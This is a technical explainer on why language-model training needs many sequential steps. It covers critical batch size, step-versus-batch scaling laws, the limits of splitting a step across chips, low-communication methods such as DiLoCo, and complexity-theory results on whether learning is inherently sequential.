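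They measured the limit directly instead. They trained copies of a partly trained model for another 2 billion tokens each, using several batch sizes and raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a rule suited to Adam. They defined the critical batch size at that point in training as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes.

They did this at many points in the training of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two language models with openly available training data. In both, the critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. This is a much worse result than McCandlish and colleagues got on their own tasks, and a good reason to check the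 noise scale before using it for large language models. The direct measurements still confirm that a critical batch size exists.

The leveling off is hard to reconcile with a law in which the critical batch size keeps growing as *D*^0.47. A longer run spends more of its time at the plateau, so its average critical batch size rises toward the plateau but can't exceed it. If the plateau is real, the number of steps would eventually grow in proportion to the data. The square-root-like growth may therefore be too optimistic for very long runs. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curve is compatible with the earlier law.

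Increasing the batch size during training can save steps without exceeding the limit early on. Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more with a falling learning rate. One run started at 1,024 documents per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. Two other runs kept the batch size fixed.

| Documents per batch | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on answers to test questions (bits per byte) |
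|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

The growing batch reduced the number of steps from about 157,000 to 89,000 and reached a slightly lower training loss. With enough chips to keep the time per step constant, training would be up to 1.75 times as fast. But the losses differ by less than the 0.01 that the same researchers treat as noise, and there was only one run of each kind. By that standard, the large fixed batch also matched the others, with less than half the steps of the growing one. The small batch did best on the test questions and the large one did worst, so reducing the number of steps may have slightly hurt test performance.

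### Laws with separate terms for steps and batch size

Most scaling laws for loss count only the total data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits the data into the batch size *M*, in tokens, and the number of steps *K*, so that *D* = *MK*:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*M*^β + *C*/*K*^γ

Here *E* is the loss that no model can remove, and *A*, *B*, *C* and the exponents come from fitting. If *K* is too small, the last term alone keeps the loss above the target, whatever the batch size. The formula therefore implies a minimum number of steps, as the older formula also does.

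The two formulas give different results for very small batches. In the older one, the smallest batch always uses the least data, but in Schaipp's, a very small batch also keeps the loss high, so each data budget has an optimal batch size between the very small and the very large. The optimal batch size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, while the critical batch size is the largest a developer can use before the waste becomes serious. The optimum is fairly broad, since batch sizes within a range of about a factor of four waste at most 5 percent of the compute.

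When fitted to 246 configurations from an earlier public set of training runs, Schaipp's law gives an optimal batch size of 0.667 × *D*^0.566 tokens. It also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' main finding that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data but hardly on model size. The result for data is a real test because the runs came from another group, but the result for model size is weaker evidence because the formula assumes that the batch and step terms don't depend on model size.

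The exponent for the optimal batch size is uncertain. The four fits that Schaipp compares, including his own, have exponents between 0.38 and 0.69. With the optimal batch size, training on 100 times as much data would therefore take between 4 and 17 times as many steps, or about 7 times as many under Schaipp's fit. That fit also has *E* equal to zero, which can't be right for text, so it is more reliable for choosing batch sizes than for predicting the loss.

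Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, also found that the smallest batch doesn't always need the least data. They trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with a constant learning rate, as many developers now do for most of a run. Smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss early in training, but larger batches needed less later on. Their replacement formula includes a minimum batch size, below which a model never reaches the target loss. Both this minimum and the optimal batch size rise as the target loss falls.

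Part of the crossing probably comes from using the same learning rate for every batch size. Small batches have noisier gradients, so at the same learning rate the parameters keep jittering around a good solution. Zhang and colleagues also held the learning rate constant during most of training, but they tested an average of the parameters over many recent steps, which removes much of the jitter, and the older formula fitted their runs well. The crossing therefore limits where the older formula applies, mainly at small batch sizes, but training still needs a minimum number of steps however large the batch.

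The best way to vary the batch also depends on the learning rate. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, derived a schedule from the theory of convex functions, which have a single valley:

batch size at a step ∝ learning rate at that step / √(sum of the learning rates still to come)

Few steps remain to correct noise that enters late in training, so late batches should be larger unless the learning rate has already fallen. With a constant learning rate, the best batch size starts at half its average, reaches the average after three quarters of the steps and grows steeply at the end. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the best batch size is constant. This fits the success of the growing batch on OLMo 1B, where the learning rate was scheduled for a run of 4 trillion tokens and had barely begun to fall by 608 billion.

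In tests on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, these schedules improved compute efficiency by 6 to 15 percent. This gain is useful but small compared with the elevenfold increase in steps from 100 times the data. Li and colleagues also tested whether developers could save steps by enlarging the batch instead of lowering the learning rate. With the same data, the runs that lowered the learning rate always reached a lower loss.

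### Can a better optimizer reduce the number of steps?

The critical batch size equals the minimum data divided by the minimum steps. An optimizer that lowers the minimum steps without changing the minimum data therefore makes larger batches useful.

Momentum can help larger batches keep shortening training. It adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each update, which keeps the parameters moving in directions where the gradients agree. Shallue and colleagues found that momentum made no difference at small batch sizes, where noise limits progress, but at larger ones it extended the range of perfect scaling and greatly reduced the number of training steps. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Adam, whose momentum helped little at 64 sequences per batch and helped more with each doubling of the batch size.

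Even with an exact gradient, unequal curvature forces gradient descent to take many steps. In a valley that is 100 times as curved across as it is along its floor, the learning rate has to be small enough for the steep direction. Even at the ideal rate for that direction, each step removes only 1 percent of the remaining distance along the floor, so cutting that distance to a tenth takes about 230 steps. A second-order method divides the gradient by the curvature and, if the valley is a perfect parabola, reaches the bottom in one step.

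The Gauss–Newton method applies this idea to neural networks with an approximate table of curvatures. The full table has *N*² entries, or 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion parameters, so practical optimizers use approximations that need less memory and computation. McCandlish and colleagues expected that second-order methods might make data parallelism more useful, since these methods remove the delay from uneven curvature. But training would still need many steps, because the noise remains and the curvature of a real loss surface changes as the parameters move.

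Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole tables of parameters and evens out the size of the update across their different directions. Schaipp cites tests by the company Essential AI in which Muon allowed larger batches. He thinks the optimal batch size may follow a different law for each optimizer. He could not test this with his own fits, because they all used a version of Adam.

Raising the critical batch size by the same factor at every scale reduces the number of steps but doesn't change how that number grows with data. If an optimizer triples the critical batch size, a run at that size needs a third as many steps, but training on 100 times the data still takes 11 times as many steps. For the number of steps to stay constant, the critical batch size would have to grow in proportion to the data, with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.47.

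## How far can a single training step be divided among chips?

Developers can divide a training step among chips in four ways. By one estimate, combining them could keep several million H100s busy on a single run. With more chips than that, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. Far beyond that point, the delay before each message between chips arrives sets a minimum training time that adding chips can't reduce.

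| Method | What each chip gets | What chips send | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Gradients | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results of the last layer it holds | At each boundary between chips, in both passes |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every large matrix | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens' intermediate results | Before and after the experts in each layer |

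The last three are forms of model parallelism, because each chip holds only part of the model.

In data parallelism, the chips must add up their gradients. With *n* chips, summing one gradient entry on a single chip takes at least *n* − 1 messages, and sending the sum to the other chips takes another *n* − 1. Each chip therefore receives, on average, nearly two numbers per parameter in every step.

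Pipeline parallelism sends much less, but chips have to wait for one another. The second group of layers can't start until the first has finished, so developers cut the batch into pieces and feed them in one after another, as on an assembly line. With *p* groups of layers and *m* pieces,

idle share of the time = (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*)

With eight groups, the chips are idle seven eighths of the time if the batch is undivided and one ninth of the time if it is split into 56 pieces. But smaller pieces mean smaller matrices, which require more data movement per operation. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing work that no other chip depends on, but it uses about twice the memory.

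Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent exchanges of data between chips, so developers usually confine it to groups with very fast links, such as the chips in one machine or rack.

### Why developers combine the methods

When several methods of dividing a training step are combined, their chip counts multiply but their communication traffic only adds. Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter language model from 2023, used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

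With data parallelism alone, every chip would have had to hold the whole model and receive about 720 gigabytes of gradients per step in a 16-bit format. At 25 gigabytes per second, the network speed per chip in NVIDIA's A100 machines, this would have taken 29 seconds, while the arithmetic takes about 3.5 seconds at peak speed. In the combined scheme, each chip holds a 64th of the model, so it receives about 11 gigabytes of gradients, which takes less than half a second. That excludes the pipeline and tensor exchanges.

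Even the best combination can't divide the work without limit. The multiplications in a matrix product form a three-dimensional block, whose sides are the batch and the two widths of the layer. Each chip gets a piece of this block. The volume of the piece corresponds to the arithmetic the chip does, and the surface corresponds to the data it has to move. Cubes have the least surface for their volume, so cutting along all three sides reduces the data to move. With eight times as many chips, the sides of each cube halve, so the arithmetic per chip falls to an eighth but the data to move fall only to a quarter. Once the links are the bottleneck, eight times the chips make the step only four times as fast.

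### The point where utilization falls

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a given run among a given number of chips. They assumed 20 tokens of data per parameter and allowed each run three months, since a much longer run risks being out of date when it ends.

Larger runs are harder to divide under these assumptions. Suppose the model becomes ten times as large and the batch size stays the same. The model needs ten times the data, so compute rises a hundredfold and the number of steps tenfold. For the run to finish in the same three months, each step has to do ten times the arithmetic in a tenth of the time. That takes a hundred times as many chips, each doing a tenth as much work per step.

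At about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, utilization on H100s dropped below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. For mixture-of-experts models, the drop came at 7 × 10²⁸. The older A100 stayed above that threshold up to 3 × 10²⁸ for ordinary models, because the H100's arithmetic had improved more than its memory and links. The results are optimistic because the simulator leaves out chip failures. They are also sensitive to the inputs, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their simpler formulas only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

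Better hardware would move the threshold for ordinary models as follows:

| Hardware | Utilization falls beyond |
|---|---|
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 with the fast links of a single machine between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 with both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Lower latency alone allows runs 5 times as large, and faster links alone allow runs 20 times as large, but together they allow runs 2,500 times as large. With only one improvement, the other bottleneck soon limits the size of the run.

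### The latency limit

If a developer accepts low utilization, more chips can still shorten a step until latency takes up all the time. Epoch AI derives this limit in a few lines. A model with *N* parameters trained on 20*N* tokens in batches of *B* tokens needs

steps = 20*N* / *B*

Each layer contains at least two matrix multiplications that have to happen one after the other, and each takes some minimum time however many chips share it. A step goes through all the layers forward and then backward, so

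shortest step = 2 × 2 × layers × latency

Multiplying the two gives

shortest training time = 80 × *N* × layers × latency / *B*

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured that an A100 needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix multiplication. They doubled this to a latency of 9 microseconds to allow for the network. With 120 layers, a step then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 360 trillion parameters. By the 6*ND* rule, training this model takes 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 2 × 10³¹.

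The maximum model size is inversely proportional to latency, and compute grows with the square of model size. Halving latency therefore allows four times as much compute in the same three months. But since 2017, latency has improved more slowly than any other important property of the hardware.

By the same formula, a training step for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, takes at least 4 × 126 × 9 microseconds, or 4.5 milliseconds. The 1.2 million steps that Meta planned would take at least an hour and a half. Meta's run took at least 78 days, more than a thousand times as long, so latency was almost irrelevant.

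No one could train the model in an hour and a half, though, because the formula includes only latency. Doing the arithmetic in that time would take about 7 million H100s at peak speed. Each chip's share of a matrix multiplication would be a block of roughly 1,800 by 1,800 by 1,800, and sending one face of it over the H100's network would take more than 100 microseconds, not 9. The formula also treats attention as running alongside the rest of the layer. In Llama, attention comes first, so each layer has about six multiplications in sequence instead of two, which roughly triples the minimum training time. Exchanging gradients, updating the parameters and recovering from breakdowns would add more time.

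### Larger batches raise both limits

If the batch size doubles, training needs half as many steps, so each step can take twice as long. This allows a model twice as large, which takes four times the compute, to be trained in the same three months. Adding layers reduces the size of the largest possible run, because layers have to run in sequence. The largest run grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. The threshold for high utilization follows the same rule, because a larger batch also gives each chip more work per step.

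In their main estimate, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the usable batch size grows with the cube root of the data. The number of layers grows at nearly the same rate in practice, so the effects of the two almost cancel. Zhang and colleagues measured faster growth in the critical batch size, with an exponent of 0.47 instead of a third. When Epoch AI used Zhang and colleagues' scaling law in the simulator, utilization started to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

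This is a very long extrapolation. A compute-optimal run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would use about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more than 100,000 times as much data as the runs behind the law. The law gives a batch size of 340 million tokens for such a run, but in the OLMo models the critical batch size leveled off at around 17 million. If the same happens in larger models, most of the gain disappears. The Chinese company DeepSeek, however, reported batch sizes that grow even faster, which would move the threshold to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

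### How close are the data centers of 2026?

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At the usual estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, those 70 runs would total 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than double Fairwater's capacity by the end of 2026. A three-month run on all of Colossus 2 would then use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the amount at which H100s would start to lose utilization. Companies also use these sites for experiments, so their largest runs are probably smaller.

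Lee forecast that at the end of 2027 a single site could do over 225 such runs a month, or about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. That is close to the H100 threshold, but the site won't contain H100s. In GB300 racks, 72 chips share fast links, compared with eight in an H100 machine, and the network between racks is twice as fast per chip. This is a step toward linking all chips at the fast speed, a change that raised the threshold twentyfold in the simulator. But the GB300's peak speed in a 4-bit format is about 15 times the H100's in a 16-bit one, so training in 4 bits uses up much of the improvement. The threshold for current hardware is probably above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but it is hard to tell by how much.

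The latency limit is thousands of times beyond the capacity of any of these sites, and developers would run out of money before reaching it. At September 2024 rental prices, a 10³⁰ FLOP training run on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Training with less communication

Data parallelism exchanges gradients at every step, but a developer can instead let several copies of the model train separately for a while and then average their parameters. This method, called local SGD, has existed for decades. If the copies take a single plain gradient step between averages, local SGD is the same as data parallelism. With more steps between averages, the copies communicate less, but their parameters drift apart because each copy trains on different data.

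DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, handles the averaging differently. Each copy trains for *H* steps with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. The system then computes

average change = average of (shared parameters − parameters of each copy)

and treats the result as a gradient. A second optimizer with momentum uses it to update the shared parameters, and every copy continues from there. This works better than plain averaging. Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*, but all of it still comes at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends a different part of the model at different steps while the chips continue training, and shortens each number to 4 bits.

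Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with data parallelism on the same amount of data. Their copies synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data parallelism:

| Copies | 35 million parameters | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
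| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | not tested |

Using several copies raises the loss, but the increase shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears. With four copies the trend seems to stop, since the increase was 0.006 at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. By the study's fit of loss to model size, a loss 0.3 percent higher is about as bad as losing 6 percent of the compute, and the 1.1 percent increase for eight copies is about as bad as losing 20 percent.

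Other researchers got worse results with DiLoCo. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), it ended with a validation loss of 2.802, against 2.723 for data parallelism, a gap of 2.9 percent. The paper's own method, which adapts the time between synchronizations, narrowed the gap to 2.2 percent with 27 percent less traffic than DiLoCo. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Charles and colleagues searched widely for DiLoCo's best settings, while *AutoLoCo* took them from earlier work. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes DiLoCo's worse performance to drift, which increases with more steps between synchronizations. Charles and colleagues saw the same effect up to 300 steps, but it was weaker in larger models.

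DiLoCo can save a lot of bandwidth. Charles and colleagues simulated training Llama 3.1 405B with steps of 26 seconds. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, data parallelism between sites needed 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 34 when it synchronized every 100 steps and 13 when it synchronized every 300. Meta's steps took about six seconds, so all these figures would be about four times higher for its cluster.

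Chips can also send less data without training separate copies of the model for long. *DeToNATION* describes a method that exchanges only the fast-changing parts of the gradient and reaches a similar validation loss. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces waiting by keeping the copies only approximately equal, and its convergence is comparable to DiLoCo's.

### Copies that don't wait for one another

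In DiLoCo, a broken or slow site still holds up all the others at each synchronization. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence. Each copy of the model trains continuously and sends one of 24 parts of its parameters to a central program at every step. The program needs only one copy to respond, waits briefly for others if there is time, and gives more weight to copies that have processed more data.

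In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centers and one-second steps, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 when the numbers sent between data centers were shortened to 4 bits. Shortening them to 4 bits raised the loss of a smaller model by only 0.09 percent, but shortening them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

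After training on a trillion tokens, the decoupled 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for one trained with data parallelism. After further training on instructions and examples, the decoupled model did better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

Decoupling the copies of a model helps most when chips fail often. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, data parallelism spent 58 percent of the cluster's time on useful work, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Eight decoupled copies raised this to 88 percent. The simulated failure rate is high compared with Meta's Llama run, where unexpected interruptions occurred at a rate of one per chip every six years or slightly less.

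In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated how reliable the long-distance fiber between sites has to be. On a very small network, missing 2 percent of the synchronizations raised the loss by 0.8 percent, less than the uncertainty of the measurement. Reddy also found that a 70-million-parameter language model tolerated 1 bit per number early in training. But 1 bit per number raised the loss of the 2-billion-parameter model in Douillard and colleagues' test by 83 percent, so the early result is weak evidence about a complete run.

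### Training across distant data centers

A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometers of fiber. If two sites that far apart exchange gradients once per six-second step, the delay hardly matters, and bandwidth is the main problem. Tensor parallelism between them would be impractical, because a model like Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 500 exchanges in each step, which would take 2.5 seconds in travel time alone. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a site and send only gradients or parameter changes between sites.

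Google was early to train across several data centers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, announced in December 2023, this way. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's linked Fairwater sites as a network that supports a single training job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that the dedicated connection lets the company distribute different kinds of work among the sites. The connection alone therefore doesn't show that a particular model was trained across multiple sites.

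A company can keep ordinary data parallelism if it has a fast enough dedicated network. Low-communication methods also work over ordinary connections. Douillard and colleagues used such a method to train a 12-billion-parameter model with eight copies in four regions of the United States, at about the same speed as in a single data center. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. They call this comparison somewhat contrived because a company would reserve extra bandwidth for a large run, and they had not.

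Limited power supply is one reason to spread training across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

### Fewer messages or fewer steps?

Synchronizing less often does not in itself reduce the number of training steps. If four copies of the model each process a quarter of a batch, they still take as many steps as one large cluster would. Every step still has to pass through all the layers in order, so the latency limit does not change.

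DiLoCo can reduce the number of steps because it works well with larger batches. According to Charles and colleagues' fits, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model is about three times as large with two DiLoCo copies as with data parallelism, so training needs about a third as many steps. The advantage grows with model size, because making both the model and its training data ten times as large multiplies the number of steps by about 5.2 with data parallelism but 3.3 with two copies. These figures are extrapolated from models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.

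Even a single copy, which has no other copies to synchronize with, doubles the best batch size, so reduced traffic is not the whole cause. The second optimizer's occasional momentum step seems to cause much of the increase. A developer with one well-connected cluster could therefore also use the second optimizer to save steps.

Douillard and colleagues tested how much training time extra copies of a model save. They used four copies to train a 2-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of data, and in other runs added more copies for half of the compute. With four extra copies, training took 75 percent of the original time, and with twelve extra it took 62 percent. Perfect scaling would give almost exactly the same times, and the loss rose by only 0.08 and 0.23 percent. Data parallelism with the same additions took 102 and 80 percent, because it had to pause while the new chips received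 the model and then exchange gradients over slow links at every step. The extra copies saved time by processing more data per step, so the savings would shrink once the combined batch became too large to be useful.

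## Is some learning sequential by nature?

Nobody has proved that training a neural network requires many sequential steps, though two bodies of theory suggest it. Optimization theorems show that some losses take many rounds to minimize, no matter how many gradients are computed in each round, but these results concern worst-case losses and methods that learn about a loss only by evaluating it at chosen points. Complexity theory covers every possible method, but its conclusion depends on an unproved conjecture.

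### Noise and distance

A training run has to overcome the noise in its gradients, and it also has to travel from the starting parameters to good ones. Parallel work removes the noise but does much less about the distance. Dekel, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Distributed Online Prediction Using Mini-Batches*, proved a bound that separates the two. It applies to convex (single-valley) losses if the gradient changes smoothly:

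excess loss ≤ 2 × distance² × curvature / steps + 2 × distance × noise / √examples

Here distance measures the size of the region to search, curvature is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and noise is the standard deviation of a single example's gradient. The noise term depends on the total number of examples, which chips can process in parallel. The distance term depends only on the number of steps, so more data per step doesn't reduce it.

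The terms are equal when the number of steps is distance × curvature × √examples / noise. With 100 times the data, the run can therefore use a batch 10 times as large but needs 10 times as many steps. Batch size thus grows as the data to the power 0.5, close to the exponent of 0.47 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the critical batch size. With accelerated methods, which use a form of momentum, the distance term on convex losses falls with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the data requires only about 3 times as many steps.

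Dekel and colleagues also worked out the speed-up when chips have to add up their gradients after each batch:

speed-up = chips / (1 + delay × chips / batch size)

The delay is the time the addition takes, measured in multiples of the time one chip needs per example. With 1,000 chips and a delay of 10, a batch of 10,000 gives a speed-up of 500 and a batch of a million gives 990. If the batch grows with the data, but more slowly than the square root of the amount of data, the speed-up approaches the number of chips as the target gets stricter. The theorem holds the number of chips fixed while the data grow without limit, so it does not cover adding ever more chips to the same job.

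### Searching many places at once

Even without noise, a computer could try to save steps by testing many points at once instead of following a single path. The mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski studied this in 1994. In his setup, an algorithm looks for the lowest point of a convex function of *d* parameters without seeing its formula. In each round it submits many points, receives the exact value and gradient at each, and only then chooses the next points. The number of points per round can be any fixed power of *d*, such as *d*² or *d*¹⁰.

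*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) considers convex functions that can have kinks but have limited slope, within a ball of fixed radius. Gradient descent, which evaluates one point per round, needs about 1/ε² rounds to get within ε of the minimum. Balkanski and Singer proved that evaluating polynomially many points per round brings no real improvement up to about *d*^(1/3) rounds, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Nemirovski had already proved a similar result for a different way of measuring distance.

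*Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) raised the limit to about √*d* rounds. The limit can't go much higher, because a parallel method from 2012 beats gradient descent after that many rounds.

The proofs rely on a function with *N* hidden directions *v*₁, *v*₂, and so on, all at right angles to one another:

*f*(*x*) = the largest of the numbers *vᵢ* · *x* − *i*γ

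A point is low only if it lies on the correct side of all *N* directions. The gradient at a point reveals only the direction whose number is largest. Because the handicap *i*γ grows along the list, this is the next undiscovered direction, unless the point lines up well with a later one. In a million dimensions, the chance that a random guess has an overlap of even 0.1 (where 1 is perfect alignment) with a given hidden direction is below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. A trillion guesses in one round therefore still reveal only one direction, and finding all of them takes about *N* rounds. Bubeck and colleagues added a "wall" that hides the undiscovered directions from most points far from the center, which let them use smaller handicaps and a longer list.

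Beyond √*d* rounds, parallel search does help. Bubeck and colleagues devised a method that needs about *d*^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds. For a million parameters, leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of rounds are:

| Accuracy (ε) | Gradient descent | Parallel method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 460 |
| 0.032 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

At an accuracy of 0.01, the parallel method takes about a fifth as many rounds as gradient descent but computes about 2 × 10¹³ gradients rather than 10,000.

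*Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends such limits to smoother functions and to searches without a boundary. It also notes that parallel hardware is very useful for computing the gradient at a single point. Data parallelism and model parallelism both do this, so the theorems don't rule out speedups from either.

The theorems may not restrict real training much. For Llama 3.1 405B, √*d* is about 636,000, roughly half of Meta's planned steps. But with the constants and logarithms included, and one query per parameter in each round, Bubeck and colleagues' theorem covers only about 1,100 rounds. Neural network losses also aren't convex. This doesn't remove the limit in the worst case, since a method that worked on every loss would have to work on convex ones too. But a language model's loss may have little in common with a function built so that each direction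 can be found only after the previous one.

### Machines that communicate occasionally

Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2021), in *The Min-Max Complexity of Distributed Stochastic Convex Optimization with Intermittent Communication*, asked what machines can gain by working alone between exchanges. In their setting, *M* machines communicate *R* times, and before each exchange every machine works out *K* noisy gradients, one after another if it likes. For smooth convex losses, they proved that no method can guarantee much more than the better of two crude ones:

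| Method | Excess loss, apart from a constant |
|---|---|
| All machines average their gradients and take one step per exchange | curvature × distance² / *R*² + noise × distance / √(*MKR*) |
| One machine takes every step and the others do nothing | curvature × distance² / (*KR*)² + noise × distance / √(*KR*) |

With 1,000 machines, 1,000 exchanges, 100 gradients between exchanges, and curvature × distance² equal to 1, the better method depends on the noise. If noise × distance is also 1, averaging leaves an excess loss about 30 times smaller than the single machine does. If noise × distance is 0.00001, the single machine's excess loss is about 30 times smaller, and the other 999 machines don't help.

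In Charles and colleagues' tests, DiLoCo with two copies seemed to get the benefits of both methods. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the hardest loss in a broad class. Woodworth and colleagues recommend using the bound to find out which extra assumptions make better methods possible. One candidate assumption is that the loss's curvature changes slowly. On a parabola, where the curvature doesn't change at all, a method that communicates only once is optimal.

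### P, NC and an open conjecture

A real training program can do more than make queries. It has the model's formula and all the data, and it might use them in a way no one has thought of. Complexity theorists address this possibility by asking what any program could achieve.

The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*. NC contains those that a parallel computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Addition is in NC, for example, because enough processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by summing them in pairs. Every problem in NC is also in P, but most theorists believe that some problems in P have no such fast parallel solution.

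The leading candidate for an inherently sequential problem is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. A gate can't be evaluated until the gates that feed it have been, and there is no obvious way to skip ahead. The problem is P-complete, so a fast parallel solution to it would yield one for every problem in P. If P differs from NC, the class of problems with fast parallel solutions, then no P-complete problem has such a solution.

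The conjecture appears to be still open in December 2026, although researchers and AI systems settled several related questions that year. In June, five researchers showed that bipartite matching, the problem of pairing up two groups such as workers and jobs, is in NC. Whether it was had been a central open problem since the 1980s, according to Aaronson's *Bipartite matching is in NC!* The fast parallel algorithms already known for matching needed random numbers. OpenAI's results in October included a proof that random numbers add no power to programs with very little memory, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check). None of these results settles whether P equals NC. P versus NP is also open, according to *Uneasy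 Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

Wide agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seemed a year earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorists had relied on. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. The belief that P ≠ NC likewise depends on judgment and on decades of failed attempts to find fast parallel algorithms.

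Even a proof that training is sequential by nature would leave a lot of room to speed it up. A program that reduced the number of sequential steps to its square root would cut a million steps to a thousand, but it would not count as fast in this theory, which requires the number of steps to grow no faster than a power of the logarithm. Approximate answers can also be easier to find. Linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints, is P-complete, but in 1993 Michael Luby and Noam Nisan found a fast parallel method that approximately solves an important special case. Reproducing a given training run exactly resembles the circuit problem, since every update uses the result of the one before, but a developer could use any parameters with an equally low loss.

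### Serial answers and serial training

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) applies the theory to machine learning. Its hypothesis is that progress on problems such as reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation requires more sequential computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough.

Liu and colleagues' main argument is about how a trained model computes an answer. A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, while the number of collisions in a game of billiards, for instance, grows with the length of the game. If P differs from NC, such a model can't solve some problems in general in a single pass, even if the width of its layers grows polynomially. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which is called chain of thought. In tests they cite on four mathematics benchmarks, longer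 chains of reasoning scored higher than a majority vote among several answers with the same total number of tokens. They acknowledge that their argument concerns the worst case, and that a parallel method may solve most practical instances, or solve them accurately enough.

A model can learn in parallel even if it has to answer in sequence. A Transformer has to write a solution one token at a time, but when it trains on a stored solution of 1,000 tokens, the whole text is already there, so the chips can work on all 1,000 predictions at once.

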